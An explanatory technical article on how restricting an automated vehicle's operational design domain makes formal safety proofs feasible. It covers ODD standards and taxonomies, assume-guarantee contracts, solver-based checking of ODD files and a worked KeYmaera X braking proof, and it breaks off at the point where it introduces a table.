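# Restricting where and when an autonomous system may operate, so that its safety can be proved

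## Operating domains, environment models and safety contracts

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an autonomous system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, kinds of weather and hours of the day. Makers of self-driving vehicles use ODDs mainly to state what a vehicle can do, but an ODD can also help to prove that the vehicle is safe. Such a proof requires a mathematical description of the vehicle's surroundings. Nobody can write an adequate description of the whole world, but describing a few dry motorways looks far more feasible. The idea is most developed for cars, though it also applies to aircraft and software agents.

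Suppose the maker of a car that drives itself within its lane at up to 100 km/h, anywhere, wants to prove that it never hits anything in front of it. At 100 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop after the brakes engage. On ice, where it might manage only 1 m/s², it needs 386 metres. So the maker has to know the grip and slope of every road the car might meet. It also has to know how far the sensors reach in fog, at night and over the brow of a hill, how hard a vehicle ahead can brake, and what might enter the lane, including children, deer, a mattress fallen from a roof rack, or an oncoming driver overtaking on a country road.

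If the same car is restricted to a few named motorways, in dry weather and by day, its maker can list what it has to know. A surveyor can measure the steepest slope and the tightest bend, and tyre engineers can test for the least grip dry asphalt gives. The law bans pedestrians and cyclists from the road, and a barrier separates oncoming traffic. Some of the list is still difficult, because loads fall off lorries in dry weather too, and people get out of broken-down cars.

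### The vocabulary

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2018), SAE International's taxonomy of driving automation. It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These include limits of weather, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One example in *J3016* is a lorry that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024) lists the conditions for a system on sale, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot: an Autobahn in heavy traffic, at least two lanes, no tunnels, visible lane markings and a speed of up to 60 km/h. The system hands driving back to the human in heavy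 rain, in heavy fog or at a construction site.

The first edition of the SAE taxonomy, from 2014, used the term "driving mode". The revised edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), made ODD the preferred term for many of the same uses.

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. In the example, the ADS is the equipment and code that steer, brake and monitor the road while the system is engaged.

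The *operational domain* consists of the conditions that actually occur where people use a system, whether or not anyone designed the system for them. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats the ODD as a subset of the operational domain. For example, if road type has three values (motorway, regional, rural), time of day has two (day, night) and surface has two (dry, wet), the operational domain has twelve combinations. The unrestricted car needs all twelve in its ODD, while the restricted car needs only (motorway, day, dry), and only on the named roads.

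ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying ODDs, uses the term *current operational domain* for the conditions immediately around the vehicle at a given moment. If rain starts, the restricted car's current operational domain changes from (motorway, day, dry) to (motorway, day, wet). The car is now outside its ODD, an event known as an ODD exit. If nobody takes the wheel, the car should then bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, which ISO and SAE International define as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. It could, for example, stop on the hard shoulder.

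### What a proof takes as input

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system $S$, a model of the environment $E$, and the property $\Phi$ that the system should have. A program then tries to settle whether

$$S \parallel E \models \Phi,$$

that is, whether the system, running together with its environment, always satisfies the property. If the answer is no, the program typically outputs a counterexample, an execution in which things go wrong.

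The *environment model* $E$ is the mathematical description of everything outside the system that the proof takes into account. For the restricted car, it might consist of three statements: grip never falls below a given value, no vehicle ahead brakes harder than a given rate, and no obstacle first appears closer than a given distance. The proof does not account for anything $E$ omits, even if it affects safety on the road.

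Engineers can build these assumptions into the result itself by writing it as an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair $(A, G)$ of assumptions and guarantees. *Pacti* (2023), a paper on design with such contracts, gives the standard reading: a component implements the contract if it satisfies the guarantees whenever its environment meets the assumptions. In the example, $A$ is the three statements about grip, braking and obstacles, and $G$ is the statement that the car never hits anything in front. The same idea has a compact form in sets. Let $\mathbb{M}$ be all conceivable histories of the car and its surroundings, $A$ and $G$ the histories in which the assumptions and the guarantees hold, and $B$ the histories that this particular car can produce. The car meets the contract if

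$$B \cap A \subseteq G.$$

The contract constrains only histories in $A$, so a car that skids into a lorry in the rain has not broken a contract that assumes dry roads. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) makes this explicit by replacing $G$ with its "saturated" form, $G \cup (\mathbb{M} \setminus A)$, so that every history that violates the assumptions automatically satisfies the contract.

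The set notation also shows what a developer gives up by narrowing a domain. One saturated contract *refines* another if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees no weaker ($A_2 \supseteq A_1$ and $G_2 \subseteq G_1$), and any system that meets the refining contract also meets the other. A proof that a car is safe anywhere would therefore cover dry motorways, but a proof for dry motorways would not cover a wet country lane. If $A$ is empty, every car meets the contract, even one without brakes. Narrowing the domain thus makes safety easier to prove partly because the proof covers fewer conditions.

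Contracts for separate components combine into a contract for the whole. Suppose the perception software guarantees that its estimate of the distance ahead is accurate to within a metre, and the braking controller assumes this accuracy. The combined contract no longer needs that assumption, because the perception software guarantees it, and the remaining assumptions are about the outside world. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) expected whole-vehicle verification to depend on this kind of reasoning, since existing methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception.

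The ODD and the assumption $A$ describe the environment in different terms. An ODD is defined by conditions such as motorways, daylight and dry weather, while $A$ is defined by grip, deceleration and distance. Someone therefore has to show that $A$ holds wherever the ODD's conditions are met, because a theorem about the car cannot establish this.

### Two ways in which an open world is intractable

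People who call an unrestricted environment "intractable" may mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

A model of the environment can grow too large to analyse. Ten yes-or-no attributes of the surroundings give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion, before the model includes any movement. Seshia and colleagues write that for a car in rush-hour city traffic, it may be impossible to define all the variables precisely, let alone the behaviours. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, points to considerable uncertainty even about how many people and machines are present.

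Modellers have long handled unknown environments in verification by over-approximating them, which means letting the environment do anything that a few loose constraints permit, including things that could never happen. If the system is safe even then, it is safe in reality. This works for device drivers, whose interface with the rest of the computer is well defined. For a car, however, the model allows a wall to appear from nowhere five metres ahead, and the verifier returns this as a counterexample. Seshia and colleagues judge that the method produces so many unrealistic counterexamples of this kind that it becomes useless.

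Measuring safety by counting miles, instead of modelling the world, also has a problem of scale. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and ask for a machine a thousand times better. Evidence for that rate would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even that might not be enough, because they prove that a car whose true rate is one accident in $N$ hours has a chance of at least $e^{-2}$, about 13 per cent, of driving $N$ hours without any. They also argue that the count must restart after every change to the planning software. The thousandfold target is their own choice, but even a target a hundred times laxer would require about 300 million miles.

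"Intractable" can also mean that the claim becomes false. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, five metres in front of a car travelling at 100 km/h. The car covers that distance in 0.18 seconds. No controller can stop it in time, so the claim "this car never hits anything in front" is false for any car in that position, and more computing power would not change that. Better modelling could rule out a wall that appears from nowhere, but it could not rule out the child, because children do run into roads.

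Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car surrounded by other vehicles cannot meet this standard, because nothing it does can ensure that none of them will crash into it. They instead require that the car never *cause* an accident and that it be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They call the resulting rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, recasts the rules in assume-guarantee form, with collision avoidance as a theorem for those who comply. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, carried out in a theorem prover, for motion along the lane.

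Restricting the domain limits the surroundings a car must handle, rather than the safety claim made about it. A motorway, for example, has no parked vans and usually no children. The two remedies go together, because a car on a dry motorway by day can still have vehicles on every side. Its maker can promise something about whether the car will hit them, but very little about collisions caused by other drivers.

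Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, writing at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, regard the ability to drive everywhere, "rather than in a select few cities", as a condition of staying in business. On that view, a proof that covers only a few named roads may be sound but have too little commercial value to be worth having. This explains why a developer will keep wanting to widen a domain after the proof is done.

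### The strategy in four steps

Fremont and colleagues observe that design-time techniques can guarantee safety only for a specified operating environment, so the guarantee needs support while the car is running. Guidance from the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. If they cannot show enough safety, they may have to restrict the conditions further. Adding the gap between the domain and the model gives four steps:

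1. Write the domain down. This goes wrong if "dry" leaves it open whether a road still damp in the shade of a bridge counts.
2. Prove the contract inside the domain. The proof may not go through, or it may go through only for an idealised car whose brakes respond instantly.
3. Keep the system inside the domain. The car may miss the first rain, or notice it too late to stop safely.
4. Show that the model left out nothing important. A driver comes the wrong way down a dry, sunlit motorway. The car is inside its ODD, the proof contains no error, the monitor has nothing to report, and there is a head-on collision.

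Each step can fail while the other three succeed, and a good result on one is poor evidence about the rest.

The first three constrain one another. Seshia and colleagues want the proof to use the weakest assumptions that suffice, because these allow the largest domain. They also want assumptions that the system can monitor efficiently as it runs, and accept that this may require stronger ones. For example, our car might be safe on a damp road, but if its sensors cannot distinguish damp roads from soaked ones, its maker has to exclude both. The ODD is then smaller than the range of conditions in which the car is safe.

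The fourth step is harder to automate. One program can check a proof and another can compare the weather with a specification, but neither can detect what the modeller never thought of. Testing helps somewhat. Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 1,000 variants of a scene in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing, then repeated a selection on a track with a real vehicle and a robotic dummy. Behaviour in simulation and on the track broadly agreed, but the vehicle's paths differed significantly, and the test covered only one scene, which someone had already thought to model.

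ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence of the place where the vehicle will run. It therefore calls for the boundary to be drawn objectively and for the ADS to carry out a fallback manoeuvre at an ODD exit. This helps with rain, but not with a wrong-way driver unless the ODD definition addresses wrong-way drivers and the car has a way to recognise one in time.

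## How developers write a domain down

A maker who restricts a car to "dry motorways by day" still has to decide whether "dry" refers to the weather or the road surface. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) lists the two separately, with rainfall under weather, measured in millimetres per hour, and "wet road" under road surface. A domain that excludes only rain therefore still includes wet roads, such as a damp patch under a bridge.

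### The standard lists

Khastgir wrote this list for BSI, the British standards body, which published it as PAS 1883. The list fed into the international standard, ISO 34503, whose first edition, from August 2023, is still the one ISO lists as published. BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a companion to ISO 34503. BSI's *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025) leaves out the material that the international standard replaced, and adds examples and more on the grammar of an ODD definition. The current list of attributes is therefore in ISO 34503.

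ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released version 1.0.0 of the OpenODD file format in April 2025. OpenODD takes its attributes from an outside list, such as ISO's. A developer can use it to store an ODD as YAML (a plain-text format of names and values), as a spreadsheet or in a language for test scenarios, and to convert between them.

Khastgir's list has three main branches, which ISO kept:

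| Branch | Main divisions | Sample entries |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, fixed and temporary road structures | Motorway, lane width, T-junction, tunnel, wet road, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particulates, illumination, connectivity | Rainfall, fog, volcanic ash, daylight above 2,000 lux, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic, subject vehicle | Density of traffic, type of road user, presence of ambulances, the automated vehicle's own speed |

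Many entries need a number before anyone can test them. Khastgir suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and a cloudburst above that. Makers may choose other bands, and an example in ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops over 1 mm across. If two makers both exclude "heavy rain" but use these different definitions, 6 mm/h of large drops puts one car outside its ODD and leaves the other inside. Khastgir also asks for the time and area that each measurement covers, because an average can hide a much heavier burst where the car is.

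The 2020 list gives no threshold for "wet road". ISO makes whoever writes the ODD responsible for an objective measurement of every attribute, so our maker would have to define wetness, perhaps as a depth of water on the asphalt.

Naming a broad attribute also includes everything under it. If a car can cope only with light rain, its maker cannot just write "rainfall", because that would include cloudbursts. ISO applies the same rule to places, so a zone in an ODD includes everything inside it unless the author explicitly excludes it. For example, a stretch of motorway includes its tunnels, toll plazas and roadworks unless the ODD rules them out.

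Some conditions are acceptable only in combination with others. ISO's example is a car that may drive at 70 km/h without rain but only at 40 km/h in rain. Khastgir's annex gives one sample ODD twice, as a checklist and as sentences, because such dependencies are hard to express in a checklist. The sentence version can add an exception such as "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

Sentences also cause problems. The same sample allows curves with a "radius of curvature [< 1/500 m]", which literally means a radius of less than two millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a radius of more than 500 metres. An engineer would guess that, but a program that applied the limit literally would exclude every bend on a real road.

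### What a missing entry means

In the operational design domain for a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the developers answered "No" to every type of public road, "Yes" to shared space, and "Not applicable" to every question about lanes. ISO lets authors omit irrelevant attributes in some formats, but then a reader cannot tell whether the author judged a missing attribute irrelevant or forgot it.

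ASAM's concept paper has developers declare a mode for each operational design domain (ODD), which determines how to treat attributes they don't mention. In *permissive* mode, the ODD includes everything in the taxonomy that they have not excluded. In *restrictive* mode, it includes only what they have listed. In ASAM's example, a permissive ODD that does not mention lane width includes lanes of any width, even 1.5 metres, which is narrower than most cars.

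Restrictive mode looks like the better default for a safety proof. If the author forgets to mention tunnels, the car cannot use them, which is an inconvenience. In permissive mode, the same omission would extend the safety claim to tunnels, even though nobody had considered them.

Neither mode helps with a condition that is missing from the taxonomy. Khastgir's list has no entry for a driver coming the wrong way down a motorway, so a developer writing an ODD has nothing to tick or leave blank. Reading a restrictive ODD as forbidding everything it does not name would not work, because every real road has some feature that no list includes, such as the colour of the gravel on the verge, and the car would never be inside its domain. ASAM accepts that completeness can only be relative, since a developer can settle every attribute in a given taxonomy but no taxonomy can cover every condition.

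### From a list to a formula

Shakeri puts all this into mathematics. Each attribute $A_i$ has a data type $\mathcal{D}_i$, the set of values it can take, which for speed is the real numbers. The operational domain is then every combination of values:

$$OD = \mathcal{D}_1 \times \mathcal{D}_2 \times \dots \times \mathcal{D}_n.$$

A *statement* compares one attribute with one value, as in "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60". An *ODD specification* joins statements with "and" and "not", which are enough to build "or" and "if … then" as well. The ODD is the set of combinations that make the specification true:

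$$ODD = \{\, v \in OD : \mathrm{Spec}(v) = \text{true} \,\}.$$

Shakeri distinguishes the specification from the operational design domain (ODD) because the specification is a finite text, while the ODD it describes can be an infinite set. An onboard monitor has to check whether the current operational domain, a single element of $OD$, satisfies the specification.

Writing the formula forces developers to make choices that the prose leaves open. Shakeri's example is a system for motorways, "where pedestrians are prohibited", at up to 60 km/h. The formula instead has an attribute for the *presence* of a pedestrian and requires it to be false. If someone climbs out of a broken-down car and walks along the hard shoulder, pedestrians are still prohibited on the road, so the system's car is inside the ODD as the prose describes it. Under the formula, the car has left its ODD if the hard shoulder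 counts as part of the road. The speed limit also changes slightly, from "up to" 60 km/h in the prose to strictly less than 60 in the formula.

The formula also describes only a single moment. ISO would allow a maker to include up to two minutes of heavy rain in the ODD. The car would then be inside its ODD after one minute of rain and outside it after three, even if the road type, light and rainfall are identical. The maker can solve this by adding an attribute for how long the rain has lasted. Shakeri leaves a fuller treatment of time to later work, along with errors in measuring the attributes.

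### Letting a solver check the file

Once an ODD is a formula, a program can look for contradictions in it. Suppose our maker uses five attributes: road type, light, rainfall, surface and speed. The first four rules restrict the car to motorways, daylight, no rain and a dry surface. The engineers responsible for the sensors add a limit of 60 km/h, because the camera cannot see far enough for more. Their colleagues who study traffic worry about a slow car among fast lorries, and add that on a motorway the car must drive at 80 km/h or more. The specification is now

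$$
\begin{aligned}
&(\text{road} = \text{motorway}) \wedge (\text{light} = \text{day}) \wedge (\text{rain} = 0) \wedge (\text{surface} = \text{dry}) \\
&\wedge (\text{speed} \le 60) \wedge (\text{road} = \text{motorway} \Rightarrow \text{speed} \ge 80).
\end{aligned}
$$

No combination of values satisfies it. The first rule puts the car on a motorway, the last then requires at least 80 km/h, and the sensor team's rule allows at most 60. Any two of these three rules are compatible, so a reviewer who compared them in pairs would find nothing wrong. A car can drive at 50 km/h on a motorway if no rule requires 80, and on a rural road the 80 km/h minimum does not apply.

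*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that finds such faults automatically. The tool translates an ODD from YAML into SMT-LIB, the input language of programs called SMT solvers. Given a formula about numbers, words and true-or-false values, a solver searches for values that make it true. It returns "SAT" if it finds some and "UNSAT" if it can show that none exist. Developers previously translated ODDs by hand, which Rafie and colleagues describe as slow and error-prone.

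The tool offers two checks. The *consistency* check gives the solver only the ODD, and UNSAT means that the ODD contradicts itself, as ours does. The *conformance* check adds the current conditions as further statements, and the result is SAT if they fit the ODD and UNSAT if they do not.

Rafie and colleagues demonstrate the second check on a parking assistant. Its ODD requires a parking space longer than 12 metres on a curve. It excludes spaces on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane if they are also covered by a puddle or snow. In the example, the car finds a 13-metre space on a curve, but the space is on the shoulder and covered by snow. The space meets the requirement but is excluded, so the solver returns UNSAT. If the user checks only the requirement, the solver returns SAT.

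A consistent ODD can still contain a mistake. Suppose the maker widens the first rule to "motorway or regional road" and leaves the two speed rules unchanged. The solver finds a solution, a regional road at 50 km/h, and returns SAT. The car still cannot use a motorway at any speed, and the maker may not notice. To catch this, the maker has to repeat the check for each road type the ODD should allow, for example by adding "road = motorway" as a current condition.

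The conformance check has a similar weakness when information is missing. Suppose the parking assistant's surface sensor fails, so the file of current conditions has no line for the surface. In the encoding that Rafie and colleagues print, the solver can then choose any surface, including a dry one, and return SAT even though the real space is under snow. A safer check would test whether *any* surface consistent with the readings violates the ODD. The solver could run this check too, but a developer would have to encode it.

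The evaluation covers the translation better than it covers these questions of meaning. Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 unit tests that compare the tool's output with the output they expected. Passing these tests shows that the tool translates as they intended, but not that the intended translation is correct. They also report that the tool worked on material from a manufacturer, which outsiders cannot examine because it is confidential. To measure speed, they checked between 10 and 5,000 sets of current conditions against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of sets, which is unsurprising because the tool restarts the solver for each set.

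*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent errors earlier, while a developer is still filling in the file. It uses Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files, to turn ISO's taxonomy into templates in which every entry has a type and, where suitable, a permitted range and a default value. A developer has to choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic, because that entry has no default, but can leave many others as they are. In the paper's demonstration, the template caps the speed limit at 30, and Pkl rejects a file that sets it to 31.

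A template with a fixed list of surfaces would reject a misspelt surface, which a solver may not catch. VeriODD's printed formulas represent the surface as free text, so the solver treats "snowcovered" and "snow_covered" as different surfaces. If a misspelling got past VeriODD's parser, the exclusion for snow would no longer apply. However, a template checks the values an author has entered and does not search all possible values for a contradiction, as a solver does.

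Skoglund and colleagues support only restrictive ODDs, and argue that defaults and templates can reproduce the permissive style. Defaults still carry some of that style's risk, because an author can accept a value without thinking about it. A template's ranges can also carry assumptions from one project to another. For instance, their template allows lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, but the sample ODD in Khastgir's annex requires lanes at least 3.7 metres wide, so an author would have to change the template to write that ODD.

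They scored their approach against eight criteria of their own and judged that it fully met five and partly met three: readability for reviewers, the tracking of safety requirements, and the link to test scenarios. They call the result an initial proof of concept that may contain errors.

### How far a list narrows the world

Ten attributes with four values each give $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. If the developer narrows each attribute to two values, only 1,024 combinations remain, which is one in every 1,024 of the original. Modest restrictions can therefore greatly reduce the work of testing and proof.

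The calculation assumes that the ten attributes are the ones that matter. If the list omits an eleventh attribute that also has four values, such as how hard the vehicle ahead brakes, each of the 1,024 listed combinations covers four different situations on the road. The total is then 4,096, because the maker's restrictions do not narrow the omitted attribute.

Nobody has settled how long the list of attributes should be. Shakeri mentions several attempts, including six categories from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, and a list by Koopman and Fratrik that covers terrain and environmental conditions, among other things. Both Khastgir and ISO let developers add attributes. A longer list leaves less out, but the car must then measure more, and its sensors must be able to detect the boundary set for each attribute. Some researchers instead derive the boundary from data on where a system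 performs well, but they must still decide what to record first.

### Other road users

The lists describe places and weather in far more detail than they describe people. Khastgir divides scenery into six groups, with subdivisions as fine as whether a roundabout has traffic lights. Wind can have up to thirteen bands, from calm to hurricane. Traffic has five entries: density, volume, flow rate, type of road user and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. Road users include pedestrians, animals and parked cars, so an ODD can specify who may be on the road, but none of the five entries covers how they behave. The list does cover the behaviour of the automated car itself, such as whether it can change lanes. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the scope of the 2025 revision includes extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users,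 which again concern who is present.

ISO deliberately leaves the behaviour of traffic out of an ODD. A *scenario* adds that behaviour to some part of the ODD. For example, an ODD might include a T-junction with passenger cars, and a scenario might add a car that pulls out of the side road without looking. To test a system, engineers combine conditions from the ODD with behaviours, including undesirable ones, from a separate library.

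There are good reasons to treat conditions such as rain separately from events such as another driver braking hard. Sensors and forecasts can warn of rain early enough for a car to leave the motorway, but there is often no warning before the driver ahead brakes hard, and by then it is too late for an ODD exit to help. Excluding hard braking from the ODD would also let a manufacturer avoid responsibility for the crashes that matter most, since any collision after hard braking would fall outside the domain.

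But the contract for our restricted car assumes that no vehicle ahead brakes harder than a given rate, and the standard lists have no entry from which its maker could derive that rate. The entry for type of road user helps a little, because the maker can exclude motorcycles and then measure how hard the remaining kinds of vehicle can physically brake. Those measurements can't show, though, whether one of the drivers will turn round and come back the wrong way.

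## How a narrower domain makes a contract provable

In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) proved a safety contract for a car much like our example, which drives itself within its lane at up to 100 km/h. They began with the requirement that the car never collides with anything in front of it, which they judged too general to verify. Adding ODD conditions such as "in Gothenburg during daytime" would narrow it, but they point out that there is no standard procedure for choosing them. Their proof helps with that choice by showing what the car needs from its surroundings.

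The driving software has two parts. A *nominal controller* does the ordinary driving and requests an acceleration. It can be a neural network or anything else, and the proof treats it as a black box. The theorem is about a much simpler *safety controller*, which either passes the request on or brakes as hard as it can.

### The model, line by line

Selvaraj and colleagues write the model as a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations, and check the proof with a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. With simpler symbols, their first model is:

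$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{env}:\quad & x_c := *;\ \ ?\!\left(x_c - x \ge \tfrac{v^2}{2b}\right);\ \ r := *;\ \ ?(-c \le r \le a)\\
\textit{ctrl}:\quad & \text{if } x_c - x \ge D(v) \text{ then } u := r \text{ else } u := -b\\
\textit{plant}:\quad & \tau := 0;\ \ x' = v,\ v' = u,\ \tau' = 1\ \ \&\ \ v \ge 0 \wedge \tau \le T
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ is the car's position along the lane and $v$ is its speed. The *critical position* $x_c$ is the point by which the car must have stopped, such as the back of a stationary lorry.

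On the *env* line, ":= *" lets the environment set $x_c$ to any value. The question mark introduces a test, which here keeps only the runs in which the car can still stop before $x_c$ by braking fully, at $b$. The nominal controller then requests any acceleration $r$ from $-c$, its hardest ordinary braking, to $a$.

On the *ctrl* line, the safety controller compares the gap with a distance $D(v)$. If the gap is large enough, it passes the request on, and otherwise it brakes at $b$. On the *plant* line, the car moves for at most $T$ seconds without reversing, and then the loop starts again. The theorem is

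$$\textit{init} \rightarrow [(\textit{env};\ \textit{ctrl};\ \textit{plant})^*]\,(x \ge x_c \rightarrow v = 0).$$

In words, if the car starts with enough room to stop, it is stationary whenever it is at or beyond the critical position, no matter how many times the loop repeats.

The distance $D(v)$ comes from a worst case. Suppose the safety controller approves a request and can't intervene again for $T$ seconds. At worst, the car accelerates at $a$ the whole time, covers $vT + aT^2/2$, and reaches a speed of $v + aT$. It then has to stop from that speed, so

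$$D(v) = vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

With $b = 5$ m/s², $a = 2$ m/s² and $T = 0.5$ s, the three terms at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) are 13.9, 0.25 and 82.8 metres, for a total of about 97 metres. At 60 km/h the total is about 40 metres.

### Why the proof goes through

The loop can repeat any number of times, so nobody can check every run separately. The proof instead uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that the gap is at least the braking distance:

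$$x_c - x \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

KeYmaera X has to establish three facts about the invariant. The first is that it holds at the start, which *init* guarantees. The second is that it implies the safety property. If the car is at or beyond $x_c$, the left side is zero or negative, so $v^2/2b$ can't be positive and the car must be stationary.

Finally, one pass through the loop preserves the invariant. The safety controller approves a request only if the gap is at least $D(v)$, which allows for the worst acceleration followed by a full stop. If it brakes instead, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so the inequality still holds.

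The theorem contains no speed limit, road type or friction coefficient. It holds for all positive values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $T$, so one proof covers a lorry on ice and a sports car on dry asphalt. Narrowing the domain leaves the proof unchanged but affects whether the test on the *env* line holds on real roads, that is, whether the car always has room to stop when an obstacle appears.

### The runs that the theorem leaves out

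Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h. With $b = 5$ m/s², the car needs 28 metres to stop, so even if it braked at once, it would hit the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. The test on the *env* line fails and the model deletes the run, so the theorem is still true but does not cover this pedestrian.

Selvaraj and colleagues' test discards every run in which the gap is too short when the pedestrian appears. They have a good reason for this, since no controller could then stop the car in time. But the test also discards runs in which a more cautious car would have avoided the pedestrian because it was already slowing down beside parked vans.

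A test can also hide a mistake in the controller. In a later model, Selvaraj and colleagues make the safety controller less cautious by replacing the worst-case acceleration $a$ with the acceleration $r$ that the nominal controller requests. At a steady 100 km/h, this reduces the necessary gap from 97 to 91 metres. But putting $r$ into the formula gives the wrong answer when the car is about to stop. At 1 m/s with a request to brake at 4 m/s², the formula gives 0.1 metres, but the car needs 0.125, because the formula treats the car as if it kept braking after it stopped and rolled backwards.

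The error is only 2.5 centimetres here, but it makes the theorem false, so the formula needed a separate case. The wrong formula becomes provable if a modeller adds a test that every movement lasts exactly $T$ seconds. In the example, the car stops after 0.25 seconds and the model doesn't allow it to reverse, so it can't keep moving for the full half second, and the test excludes the run that would have exposed the error.

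### Reading an ODD off the proof

Once the proof is complete, every assumption in it is a candidate for an ODD condition or for a requirement on some other component. Selvaraj and colleagues turn their first model into four requirements:

- The nominal controller must request accelerations between $-c$ and $a$.
- The *situation assessment*, the component that turns the sensors' output into a critical position, must always report one that leaves at least $v^2/2b$.
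- If both of those hold, the safety controller must output a safe acceleration.
- The vehicle's actuators must carry out that acceleration.

The requirement on the safety controller is an assume-guarantee contract, and the theorem proves it. The other three are obligations for someone else.

The condition $v \ge 0$ on the *plant* line means that the theorem does not cover a car that slides backwards. This leads to another suggested ODD condition, which excludes roads that combine a steep slope with low friction. A developer who started with a standard list of attributes might have excluded steep roads because of the longer braking distance, and never thought of sliding backwards.

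The requirement on the situation assessment can be met only under further conditions, which have to be worked out. The simplest approach is to assume that the vehicle ahead might stop dead at any moment, which puts the critical position at its rear bumper. At 100 km/h, our car would then need a gap of 97 metres. If the vehicle ahead can only brake at a rate $B$, it will travel $v_l^2/2B$ from speed $v_l$ before it stops, and the critical position moves forward by the same distance. With both vehicles at 100 km/h and $B = 9$ m/s², that distance is 43 metres, so a gap of 54 metres is enough.

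Selvaraj and colleagues describe the assumption as the vehicle ahead braking "with at least $B$". For safety, $B$ has to be the hardest that vehicle can brake, because a vehicle that brakes harder than $B$ stops short of the predicted point. To translate the assumption into an ODD, the maker therefore has to know the hardest that any vehicle on the road can brake, including a sports car with new tyres. Evidence about typical or minimum braking would not help.

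The invariants in that work were derived by hand, with automation left to future work. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) describes a tool that derives some conditions automatically. In one example, cars in a lane keep at least a distance $d_{\text{safe}}$ apart, and a car may change lanes when the car ahead in the other lane is more than $d_{\text{change}}$ away. The user asks when the lane change is safe, and the tool returns $d_{\text{change}} - d_{\text{safe}} \ge 0$ after about 0.12 seconds. This condition is easy to guess, but the same method can produce less obvious ones. The tool uses only the variables in the model, so it cannot derive a condition that accounts for ice if the model has no variable for grip.

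### What the maker gains by restricting the domain

Restriction helps with a proof in several ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because they fail differently.

One benefit of a narrower domain is that the model has fewer agents. Some verification methods divide each variable into cells and check every combination. Suppose a modeller uses 100 cells per variable and describes each vehicle with four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for direction. One vehicle has $100^4 = 10^8$ states, and each additional vehicle multiplies the total by $10^8$. A computer that checks a billion states per second needs a tenth of a second for one vehicle, about 116 days for two and about 32 million years for three.

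Excluding a kind of road user can therefore make an infeasible calculation feasible. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) narrows the domain almost as far as possible, to two cars that never reverse on one straight lane, with limits on speed, acceleration and braking. Even so, the proof for one of the two possible orders of the cars took more than 25,000 steps, though the computer completed them in only 16 seconds.

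Dividing driving into separate kinds of situation can also limit the number of agents a proof must consider. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) use three: following a road, merging and crossing a junction. They argue that the critical cases involve at most two other vehicles, one approaching on an intersecting route and one ahead. They then show that a car that is safe in each kind of situation is also safe over a whole journey, provided the transitions between situations meet certain conditions. A maker who restricts a car to the stretches of motorway between junctions would need only the part about following a road. But the method assumes that perception is solved and that other road users obey the traffic rules.

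Selvaraj and colleagues avoid the growth in states altogether, because their model reduces everything in front of the car to a single number, $x_c$. Adding more vehicles would not lengthen the theorem, but the situation assessment would have to take all of them into account.

Restricting the domain also tightens the bounds on the parameters. The table gives the gap $D(v)$ that the safety controller needs, with $a$ and $T$ as before. A descent of 6 per cent reduces the car's braking deceleration by about 0.6 m/s².

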